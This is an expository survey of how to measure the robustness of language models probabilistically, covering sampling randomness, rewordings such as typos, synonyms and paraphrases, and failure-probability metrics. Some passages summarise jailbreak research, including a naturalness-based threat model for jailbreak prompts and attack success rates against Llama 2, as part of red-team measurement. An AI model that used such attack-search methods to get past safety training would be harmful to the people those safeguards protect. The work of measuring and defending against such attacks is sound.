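# Probabilistic robustness of language models: text inputs, sampled outputs and repeated attempts

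## What does robustness mean when prompts are text and answers are drawn at random?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when its input changes. Much of the theory was developed for image classifiers, programs that label pictures, because a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Probabilistic robustness measures how often such changes cause a failure, rather than whether any of them can.

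Robustness has no settled meaning for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) complain that studies frame it too differently to compare. Their own working definition is very broad, covering typos, paraphrases, unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks. Part of the difficulty is that the mathematics was developed for image classifiers, whereas a language model takes text as input and draws its output partly by chance. This section starts with the output, which is the easier of the two differences to address.

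### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a prompt, meaning one specific text, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

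Here q_i is the probability of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Software called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The whole calculation repeats for each new token until the answer ends. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs, and each answer a user sees is one draw from it.

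In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in which a customer-support system has four possible next tokens, with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
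| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

If denying the request counts as the failure, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes failure roughly a hundred times more likely, even though the model and prompt stay the same. Other settings can rule it out. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens (this k is unrelated to the k used for attempts below), so with k = 3 the toy system can never deny the request. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without the decoding settings used to measure it.

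Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability instead of drawing one at random. Setting the temperature to zero usually means the same thing. Software treats zero as a special case because the formula divides by the temperature.

Even greedy decoding often fails to give the same answer every time on ordinary servers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab used the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to ask Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, about the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the completions diverged further after that.

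The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. Servers process many users' prompts together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can swap them. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tiny rounding differences early in such a chain can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer.

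Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can make completions repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab used this method to get 1,000 identical completions, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34 percent, in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

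That helps people who run their own models, but customers of a commercial service may not be able to ask for greedy decoding. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, from a company that sells access to many developers' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-k and similar settings. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes the error message returned for any temperature except the default of 1. Outside testers of such a system have to treat randomness as part of what they are testing.

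### Three scores for an image classifier

In the classical theory, let h be an image classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Let δ be a small change to the pixel values from an allowed set Δ, and let μ be a probability distribution over those changes. The loss ℓ penalizes bad predictions. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares the scores, which for a single image are as follows.

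Average-case robustness is the expected loss under a random change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

Worst-case robustness, also known as adversarial robustness, is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y)$$

Probabilistic robustness rests on the chance that a random change produces a wrong label:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

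(Some papers report one minus this, the chance that the label stays correct.)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average-case score and the failure probability are the same number. They differ when the loss is graded, so that some errors count more than others, or when one adds a tolerance. Robey and colleagues add a tolerance, so that an image passes if its failure probability is no more than some small ρ. If one change in a thousand produces a wrong label, the image fails on the worst-case score, but its failure probability is 0.001, so it passes at ρ = 0.01.

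The right verdict depends on where the changes come from. Worst-case training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, and Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes account for much of that loss. That seems a good reason to tolerate one failure in a thousand when the changes come from camera noise, but a much weaker reason when somebody is searching for the change that causes it. The two kinds of protection overlap unevenly. Across the 229 trained image models in *PRBench* (2025), training against the worst case generally improved the probabilistic score too, but training for the probabilistic score did not generally produce worst-case robustness.

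The probabilistic score also depends heavily on μ. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested a standard network, ResNet-18, on images of colorectal tissue. The network labelled 90.68 percent of the clean images correctly. The same network's probabilistic robustness was 77.03 percent under random changes in colour saturation, 66.03 percent under defocus and 40.20 percent under motion blur. Its robustness is therefore undefined until someone specifies the changes and the weight given to each.

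### Two things that break

Text has no natural small step. Raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 makes no visible difference. Tokens are numbered too, but the numbers are only labels, and the next token on the list may be an unrelated word, so "x + δ" has no meaning for text. Maloyan (2026) says in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that the image framework is hard to transfer directly because text is discrete and models generate it token by token.

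The plus sign itself is easy to get rid of. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) uses functions g that turn one input into another, and writes the failure probability as

$$\mathbb{P}_{g\sim\mu}\big[h(g(x))\neq y\big]$$

This form works for text without modification, because a function g could swap two letters or replace a word with a synonym. For images, one number (the largest pixel change allowed) determines which images count as close to x, but for text a person has to decide. The neighbourhood N(x) is the set of texts that the tester treats as small changes to the prompt x. From here on, μ, the perturbation distribution, is the rule for drawing texts from N(x). How to choose N(x) and μ is a separate problem.

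A language model also has many possible outputs for one prompt. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. The model can respond safely to a prompt once and unsafely the next time with nothing changed, whereas an ordinary classifier is either right or wrong about a given image. There is usually no single correct output to compare with, so a judge (a person, a program or another model) has to decide whether each output counts as a failure.

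The yes-or-no question about a fixed input therefore becomes a number between 0 and 1. Write M(x) for the model's distribution over outputs o given the prompt x, and J(x, o) = 1 when the judge calls the output a failure. The per-query failure probability is

$$p(x) = \mathbb{P}_{o\sim M(x)}\big[J(x,o)=1\big]$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and estimate it by sampling many outputs from the same prompt. They found many prompts where this probability is below 0.01 but not zero, including some that the model almost always refuses. A prompt with p(x) = 0.01 will pass a test with one sampled output 99 times in 100, so a single safe answer is weak evidence.

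### Prompt, output, verdict

A measured failure rate can vary by chance with the prompts the tester draws, the outputs the decoder samples, and the judge's verdicts. The tester can isolate each source of variation by holding the other two fixed. If the tester samples repeatedly from the same prompt, any difference in the outputs comes from the decoder or from rounding effects, which remain at temperature zero. If the judge scores the same stored output several times, any disagreement between the verdicts comes from the judge, as can happen when the judge is itself a language model. The effect of the prompt draw is harder to measure, because this requires many prompts and many outputs for each.

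A judge can also be wrong without being random. A program that looks for certain keywords always returns the same verdict on the same output, even when that verdict is mistaken. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the true criterion it stands in for. Any measured p(x) is a failure probability according to some judge, and more repetitions don't correct that judge's consistent errors.

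### One prompt or one request

The prompt draw matters because people rarely care about one exact wording. They care about a request, which is what the user wants, whatever the words, and a request can go into many prompts. An attempt is one prompt sent and one output sampled. The per-attempt success probability θ is the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds, where success for the attacker is failure for the model:

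$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(x)\big]$$

The average covers the prompts the attacker might send, weighted by how likely the attacker is to send each. If the attacker draws rewordings from a neighbourhood according to μ, θ is the average of p over that neighbourhood. The number of attempts is k.

Both p and θ are probabilities that "an attack works", so they are easy to confuse, but p applies to one fixed prompt and θ applies to a request together with a way of choosing prompts. Suppose two requests each have ten equally likely wordings. For request A, every wording has p = 0.1. For request B, one wording has p = 1 and the other nine have p = 0. Both requests have θ = 0.1. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random for each request and samples one output per prompt should expect about 100 failures for each, and couldn't distinguish the requests from their failure totals.

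Sampling repeatedly from one prompt separates them at once. With request A, sending the same words again gives a fresh one-in-ten chance. With request B it is pointless, because a wording that failed once will fail forever and one that worked didn't need a second try. The variance of a single attempt shows the same thing in symbols:

$$\theta(1-\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(p(x)\big)$$

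θ determines the left side. On the right, the first term is the variation from sampling outputs at random, and the second is the variation between prompts. The second term is zero for request A, and the first term is zero for request B. With one output per prompt, we can estimate only the sum of the two terms.

Real models can also have a steady average while the values for individual prompts change. Chouldechova and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts and sampled 49 responses to each from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 decoding settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. The values for individual prompts varied considerably: as the temperature rose, p fell for many prompts and went from practically zero to slightly above it for others. Each prompt was a different request, so the average is over requests,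 not wordings of one request, but the arithmetic is the same. They also found that papers in the wider literature often define "attack success rate" ambiguously and that the released code often omits the calculation, so a reader can't always tell which probability a published percentage is meant to estimate.

A failure probability over rewordings is meaningful only if we specify which texts belong in N(x) and how μ weights them. If an attacker has k attempts instead of one, we also need to choose which number represents the risk and find a way to estimate it when failures are too rare to appear in a test.

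## Which rewordings of a text count as small changes?

Researchers mostly build the neighbourhood N(x) from character edits, synonym swaps or paraphrases. Generating candidate texts is easy, but excluding those that mean something else is difficult, and none of these methods does it every time.

### Character edits

Character edits imitate typing errors. A program swaps neighbouring letters, replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, adds a space or splits a word. The program needs no knowledge of the language, and the possible results are easy to count. A prompt of 100 letters has 2,500 variants with one letter replaced (100 positions, 25 other letters) and about 3.1 million with two replaced.

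Typing errors usually leave the meaning intact because readers can tell what was intended. They can't when the error produces another valid word or number. Changing one letter turns "the bridge is now safe" into "the bridge is not safe", and swapping two digits turns 15 tablets into 51. Limiting the number of edits doesn't exclude these errors, since they are already about as small as edits get.

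Such accidents seem to be rare when a program edits text at random. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typos, stray spaces, padding and paraphrases to standard test questions. They counted a change as harmless if it left the correct answer the same and removed nothing needed to find it. By that standard, 99.8 percent of the cases judged kept all the crucial information. A language model made most of the judgments, and three experts checked samples of the riskiest edits.

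Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, object that character edits usually break spelling or grammar, so a spell checker can catch them. This is a fair point about deliberate attacks, but it matters less for ordinary users, who do make typing errors that still reduce recent models' accuracy by some amount. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues found that the most damaging word-level edit lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to a minimum). A typical edit lowers accuracy less.

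More reasoning does not necessarily make a model more robust to typos. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two settings of GPT-5.4 that differ only in reasoning effort. Keyboard noise lowered average accuracy by 9.3 points in the standard setting and by 14.7 points in the one that reasons longer. The effect also depends on the task. Swapped letters lowered the older GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points on grade-school mathematics problems but did not lower it on questions about everyday physical situations. These figures are rough because each task had only 100 questions.

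### Synonym swaps

The standard construction for synonyms comes from Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. For each word x_i in a text they define a set S(x, i) of allowed replacements, which includes the word itself. The neighbourhood is every text obtainable by choosing one member of each set:

$$N(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i)\ \text{for every } i\}$$

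The candidate replacements for each word come from word vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar uses. Ordinary vectors often put "good" near "bad" because the two appear in the same sentences, so Jia and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push opposites apart. They took up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours within a maximum distance.

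A language model then filters the candidates. It scores the replacement together with the six words on either side, and the swap is allowed only if

$$\log P(\text{passage with the swap}) \ \ge\ \log P(\text{original passage}) - \delta$$

With their setting of δ = 5, a swap may make the passage up to about 148 times less probable (e⁵ ≈ 148). This limit removes nonsense, but it measures fluency, and a fluent sentence can still mean something different from the original.

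The number of allowed versions of a text is the product of the number of options for each word, so it can be very large. In the IMDB dataset of film reviews, the median review has 10³¹ allowed versions and the largest count is 10²⁷¹.

Even careful filters allow swaps that change the meaning. In the examples that Jia and colleagues print, "till" becomes "unless", "incredible" becomes "unthinkable" and three great "actors" become three great "protagonists". This happens partly because the filter checks each swap against the original surrounding words, so once a search has changed fifteen words, the text contains combinations that the language model never scored.

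Drift gets much worse if swaps can build on one another. An earlier method looked up synonyms based on the already altered text, so a word could change several times, and each change affected which others were possible. Jia and colleagues based each word's allowed substitutes on the original text and banned repeated swaps. They also found that if all words linked by chains of synonyms were treated as equivalent, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would fall into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

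Which rewordings count as small may also depend on the task, because tasks differ in what has to stay the same. Jia and colleagues wanted the correct label to stay the same, and "the toughest writing" is still a complaint, though not quite the same one as "the worst writing". La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, filtered swaps by part of speech, so that a noun would normally replace a noun. One swap that passed the filter replaced "U.S." with "China" in a science and technology story, and the classifier moved the story to world news. The swap is defensible as a test of topic classification because the topic had not changed, but it would not be acceptable as a small change to a question that somebody asks a chatbot.

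### Vectors that are not words

Because the sets are too large to search one text at a time, many researchers work with the word vectors directly. This brings back the addition and distance that text lacks, at a price that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, spell out. They begin with the image definition applied to vectors. Let x now stand for the vectors of a text, and let ε be a small radius. The continuous ball is

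$$\mathrm{Ball}_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \lVert x - x'\rVert_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

where the bars denote a chosen measure of distance. A classifier f is robust in the continuous sense if f(x') = f(x) for every point x' in this ball. The discrete ball keeps only those points that correspond to actual words, and robustness in the discrete sense requires the same answer on those alone.

Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, since every point in the discrete ball is also in the continuous one. The converse does not hold. For example, "good" might sit at 0 on a line and "nice" at 0.4, with the classifier giving the wrong label only between 0.1 and 0.2, where there are no words. With ε = 0.5, the classifier is then right on every possible text but fails the continuous test. The continuous ball contains infinitely many points that match no text, so a failure inside it may not correspond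 to any sentence a person could type.

Other shapes fit the words more closely. Jia and colleagues used the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of all the allowed replacements. Dong and colleagues used the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them, and steered their search towards the vectors of real words. With the same type of network on film reviews, accuracy under the same attack was 64.7 percent after training with the box and 79.0 percent after training with Dong and colleagues' method. Both used the same kind of list of permitted words, so much of the gain presumably comes from no longer training the network on vectors that don't represent any word.

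### Rules instead of distances

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska raise a broader problem that better geometry doesn't solve. Replacing words one for one can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller". They propose generating texts with linguistic rules that can add, remove or reorder words.

The definition requires an oracle, an imaginary perfect reader that gives the right answer on any text that fits the task and rejects any text that doesn't. If the task is to judge film reviews, the oracle rejects a recipe. A linguistic rule R turns a text s into a set of texts S′, all of which the oracle must accept.

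A rule may also change the correct answer. One of their rules, negation, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good". This changes the correct label from positive to negative, so a robust model has to change its answer too. Robustness here means remaining correct, whereas the two ball definitions require the answer to stay the same.

Write A for the model's performance on the task, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and A′ for its performance on the generated texts. The model is τ-semantically robust for the rule R and the text s if

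$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim S'}[A'] \ \ge\ A - \tau$$

With A = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, a model passes if it averages at least 0.85 on the generated texts. Because this is an average, the model can fail on every sentence of one form and still pass if that form makes up little of S′. Whether a model passes therefore depends on how often the generator produces each form, and the rule does not fix those frequencies.

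Because no oracle is available, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote sentence templates whose correct labels they knew in advance and filled the gaps from word lists. They trained small networks on sentences from film reviews until the networks labelled about 90 percent of ordinary test sentences correctly. On the templates, the same networks did about as well as chance, with accuracies of 40 to 48 percent on negation, 47 to 55 percent on sentences that mix praise and criticism, and 47 to 56 percent on sarcasm.

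Training for robustness in the continuous sense did not fix this. It raised one type of network's accuracy on negation from 38 percent to between 47 and 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, and lowered another type's accuracy on mixed sentiment from 47 percent to below 30. BERT, a language model first trained on a large body of text, did much better without robustness training, scoring 79 percent on negation, 70 percent on mixed sentiment and roughly 85 percent on sarcasm. The networks were tiny and there were few templates, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. But the experiment shows that a model can pass a test based on distances between vectors and still be unable to handle the word "not".

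The best defence of a narrow set is that it is well defined. Two testers who use the same vectors and thresholds will get exactly the same set, which is not true of "everything that means the same", so Dong and colleagues reasonably call robustness to word substitution a stepping stone towards broader robustness. A fixed set also makes proof possible. Jia and colleagues calculated the range of values that every quantity inside a network could take across all allowed combinations of swaps. For 74.2 percent of the test reviews, this guaranteed that their best network would label every allowed version correctly. A normally trained network of the same type got 7.9 percent right when a search program chose the swaps. The guarantee came with a drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 89 to 81 percent.

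That result is strong for synonym swaps, but it doesn't carry over to paraphrases. It covers sentences that no one would write and leaves out most of the ways people rephrase things.

### Paraphrases

A paraphrase may change every word and the order of the sentence, so nobody can list all the paraphrases of a text in advance. In practice, N(x) consists of the variants that a generator produces and a filter accepts. *perturber* (2026), a program that makes such variants, offers separate tools for changing the vocabulary, changing the grammar, rewriting freely, and translating into another language and back. Translating through a more distant language changes the text more, so the choice of language roughly controls the size of the change.

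Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, measured how often automatic paraphrases are valid. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks in three ways: rephrasing them directly, describing the task and then writing new instructions, and splitting that process into three steps. A person then checked about 5,000 paraphrases.

| Method | Valid on simple language tasks | Valid on harder reasoning tasks |
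|---|---|---|
| Simple rephrasing | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| Description first | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Three steps | 78.8% | 85.9% |

No method was best on both kinds of task, and between 4 and 21 percent of the paraphrases were faulty. If a tester leaves the faulty paraphrases in, a model that responds correctly to one may appear to have failed.

Automatic filters catch some of these. A common one turns both texts into vectors and measures how close they are. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used four rewritten versions of instructions for models that act as judges. The average similarity between versions was 0.93, far above the usual cut-off of 0.80, but people who rated whether two versions described the same task gave an average of 76 out of 100. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a cut-off of 0.80 evidently admits pairs that readers don't consider fully interchangeable.

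Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a stricter procedure. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original, asked a model whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information, and used a second model to check that each question implied the other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged 92 to 98 percent of them to be equivalent.

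### How much scores move between valid paraphrases

Mizrahi and colleagues still found very large effects after removing the faulty paraphrases. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the average performance of the model Flan-T5-large by 28 percent and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent. For 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two valid instructions that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

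Some of this is a scoring problem. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point out that many tests look for an answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. They tried 12 versions of the instructions on a set of science questions. With the rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to about half a point.

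Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust to rewording than people had thought. That seems right for average scores, but less so for individual questions. In their own human check, the verdict varied across the 12 versions for 27 percent of the questions.

Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 models. Average accuracy usually differed by no more than 5 points between the original wording and the paraphrases, but for up to 23 percent of questions, the result on the original differed from the most common result across all wordings. For GPT-4.1 on short factual questions, results differed in this way on 13.9 percent of questions, but gains on some cancelled losses on others, so accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

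They used deterministic decoding so that any change would come from the wording, though rounding on the servers may still have caused some of the changes. Sending the original question several times would show how often the output changes without any rewording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. They ran each prompt only once, so their estimate of the variation due to wording is only an upper limit.

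Results on more recent models are mixed. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the worst of three types of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points on average but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies which option models choose rather than whether they answer correctly, for example whether they would move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 matched pairs remained after two other models independently checked the rewrites. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. The study used one careful rewrite per prompt, and a less tidy rewording might have a larger effect.

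### Limiting prompts by how natural they are

Another approach is to judge a prompt by whether it looks like something a person might write, rather than by its closeness to an original text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* to compare jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer harmful requests. Their threat model, which specifies what an attacker may do, allows only prompts that pass a test of naturalness.

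The test uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams. From a collection of a trillion tokens, Boreiko and colleagues count how often each token follows each other token, which gives a probability P(w_n | w_{n−1}). They add one to every count so that an unseen pair does not get probability zero. The perplexity of eight tokens in a row is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

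Perplexity is the geometric mean of seven inverse probabilities, one for each pair of adjacent tokens in an eight-token window, so rare pairs raise it. A prompt qualifies if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in every such window. This threshold was chosen because 99.9 percent of real text passes it.

The rule takes little compute to apply, doesn't depend on the model under test, and shows exactly which pair of tokens caused a prompt to be rejected. But its standard for "natural" comes from a mostly English collection. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 test requests, the filter rejected 0.3 percent of the English originals, 29 percent of the German versions, 69 percent of the Finnish ones and none of the Chinese ones.

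A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also rejects more ordinary text. On 50 harmful requests, the strongest attack tested against Llama 2 7B succeeded for 90 percent of requests with no limit and for 62 percent with the limit. With a stricter threshold that rejects one in twenty ordinary texts, it succeeded for at most about 25 percent.

Requiring a prompt to be natural does not preserve the original's meaning. "How do I bake bread?" is a natural prompt, but it is not a rewording of a request for something dangerous. The judge therefore has to decide afterwards whether the output answers the original request. This suits the study of attackers, who don't care how far a prompt strays from its original wording, but it means that the permitted set is no longer a neighbourhood of x in any ordinary sense.

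### The same set with different weights

A tester needs only the set N(x) to define a worst-case score. Reporting the share of rewordings that a model handles correctly also requires the weights μ, and testers who agree on the set may still choose different weights.

Suppose a prompt has 20 replaceable words with four alternatives each, and the tester allows at most five swaps. There are C(20, j) ways to choose which j words to change and 4ʲ ways to change them, so the number of texts is

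$$\sum_{j=0}^{5}\binom{20}{j}4^{\,j} = 17{,}192{,}497$$

| Words swapped | Number of texts | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | less than 0.0001% |
| 1 | 80 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3,040 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 72,960 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 15,876,096 | 92.3% |

Drawing uniformly from this set mostly tests the largest change allowed. A tester would have to draw about 215,000 texts to expect one with exactly one swap. If the tester instead picks the number of swaps first, with one to five equally likely, a fifth of the draws will have a single swap. For a model that fails 10 percent of the time on texts with five swaps and never on the rest, uniform sampling gives a failure rate of 9.2 percent and the other method gives 2 percent, even though the model and the permitted texts are practically the same in both.

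Paraphrase tests often draw uniformly too, but from a short list. For each run, *SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) picks one of 20 paraphrases of the instructions at random and also randomizes other arbitrary choices, such as the order of the documents the model has to read. It repeats this ten times and reports the average and the spread. The weights are explicit, but they are equal only across the listed paraphrases. If 15 of the 20 were polite questions, polite questions would get three quarters of the weight.

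If a tester samples directly from a paraphrasing model, a text's weight is the probability that the model writes it and the filter keeps it. Changing the paraphrasing model, its instructions or its temperature therefore changes μ. Paraphrasing models also tend to write clean, standard prose. Romanou and colleagues suspect that this can make a question easier, either because it removes odd phrasing or because language models do better on text written by language models. The tested model could then look robust to paraphrase while still having trouble with the way people type.

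A tester could answer a more practical question by collecting the different ways people put the same request and weighting each by how often it occurs. If nine in ten users type the same four words, that wording gets 90 percent of the weight, however many alternatives exist. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Say It Another Way* that unconstrained paraphrasing misses the linguistic and demographic differences that shape real conversations, so they generate paraphrases by rules based on how users behave and check the results for realism as well as similarity. But realistic paraphrases don't show how common each wording is. Measuring that would require records of actual use, and even those would describe ordinary users rather than an attacker, who may prefer wordings that almost nobody else would choose.

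## How can robustness be stated as a probability?

The easiest case is a model that always gives the same output for the same text. The model then either succeeds or fails on each rewording in N(x). If every rewording has equal weight, the probability of failure is the share of rewordings on which the model fails.

### Counting when outputs are fixed

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured this share for text classifiers. Their neighbourhood N_r(x) contains every text that results from replacing up to r words of x with listed synonyms. If F is the classifier and y the correct label, their metric is

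$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\frac{|\{x'\in N_r(x): F(x')=y\}|}{|N_r(x)|}$$

A PR of 1 means that no allowed combination of swaps causes an error, which is the worst-case standard. Otherwise 1 − PR is the chance of an error on a text drawn uniformly from the set.

Computing PR exactly means counting the failing texts, which is harder than finding one. Finding one is a problem in the class NP, where a proposed answer is quick to check but may be slow to find. Counting them all is #P-hard, so a fast method for it could be used to quickly count the solutions to any problem in NP. Checking every combination is practical only for a few swaps. For the language model BERT, checking every combination of up to three swaps took an average of about 1 hour 47 minutes for each film review that passed. The reviews average 215 words, and Yang and colleagues wanted to allow changes to a quarter of the words.

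They therefore estimated PR by drawing N texts uniformly from the set and taking the share that BERT labelled correctly. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the truth:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}-\mathrm{PR}|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the margin of error. To keep the chance of missing by that much below δ, a tester needs

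$$N>\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For a margin of 0.025 at 99.5 percent confidence (δ = 0.005), this comes to about 4,800 draws, and Yang and colleagues used 5,000. The size of the set doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of draws is enough for a thousand rewordings or 10³¹. But a margin of 0.025 is too wide to distinguish a PR of 0.99 from one of 0.999, and narrowing it to 0.001 at the same confidence takes about three million draws.

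The results for BERT on IMDB film reviews are old, but they show how far the two kinds of score can diverge. A search program found word swaps that changed BERT's label on 89.9 percent of 1,000 reviews that the model had originally labelled correctly, with only 4.5 words replaced on average. Yet 90.66 percent of reviews had a PR above 0.9. If the two samples were alike, at least four reviews in five were both easy to attack and robust to more than 90 percent of the allowed rewordings.

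The 89.9 percent matters to a developer who expects somebody to search for weaknesses, while the 90.66 percent applies if nobody is searching and people pick synonyms roughly as if by rolling a die, a comparison Yang and colleagues make. They use the gap to explain why BERT could be so easy to fool and still work well in practice. That seems broadly right, although people don't choose words that way. Because the draws are uniform, PR also mainly measures how BERT copes with heavily altered reviews.

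The two kinds of score can also rank models differently. On a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the search succeeded on 84.5 percent of examples against BERT and 76.4 percent against an older type of network, but BERT had the better PR scores.

### Two models that fail equally often

When outputs vary, there are several reasonable ways to combine the failure probabilities p(x) of the rewordings into one score. An example with two imaginary models shows where these methods differ. Both models receive the same request, which has a very large number of equally likely rewordings.

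Model A fails 1 percent of the time on every rewording, so p(x) = 0.01 throughout. Model B always fails on 1 percent of the rewordings and never on the rest. (The two requests with ten wordings each, earlier, had the same contrast at a higher failure rate.)

Suppose somebody picks one rewording at random and sends it 100 times. With model A, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

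With model B, the chance of at least one failure is 1 percent, which is the chance of having picked a bad rewording. If the person instead sends 100 fresh rewordings once each, the chance is 63 percent for both models. The expected number of failures is one in all these cases, but if people resend a single rewording 100 times to model B, 99 in 100 of them would see no failures and the other would see 100.

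It isn't obvious which model is worse. An attacker who can only resend the same prompt does better against model A. But an ordinary user of model B never gets a usable answer if their usual phrasing is among the bad 1 percent. Model B is easier to debug because a developer can reproduce a reported failure on the first try, whereas with model A the same prompt will work 99 times in 100.

### A single probability over prompts and outputs

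The joint failure probability treats the choice of rewording and the sampling of an output as one random experiment:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu,\;o\sim M(x)}\big[J(x,o)=1\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[p(x)\big]$$

This is the per-attempt success probability θ, with μ as the rule for choosing prompts. It is 0.01 for both models.

Its great advantage is that it takes few outputs to estimate. One per prompt is enough, as long as the tester draws the prompts independently. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language built around this idea. A tester writes a program that defines the distribution of prompts, and the software draws independent prompts from it, counts the acceptable responses and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is a range for the true probability at a stated confidence. If 10 of 1,000 prompts lead to failures, the 95 percent interval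 for the failure probability runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

Writing μ as a program also lets other people run exactly the same test, which a vague description such as "paraphrased prompts" rarely allows. In one such test, Chaudhary and colleagues gave driving scenes to Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. They found with high confidence that the model gave a safe response at most 10 percent of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain.

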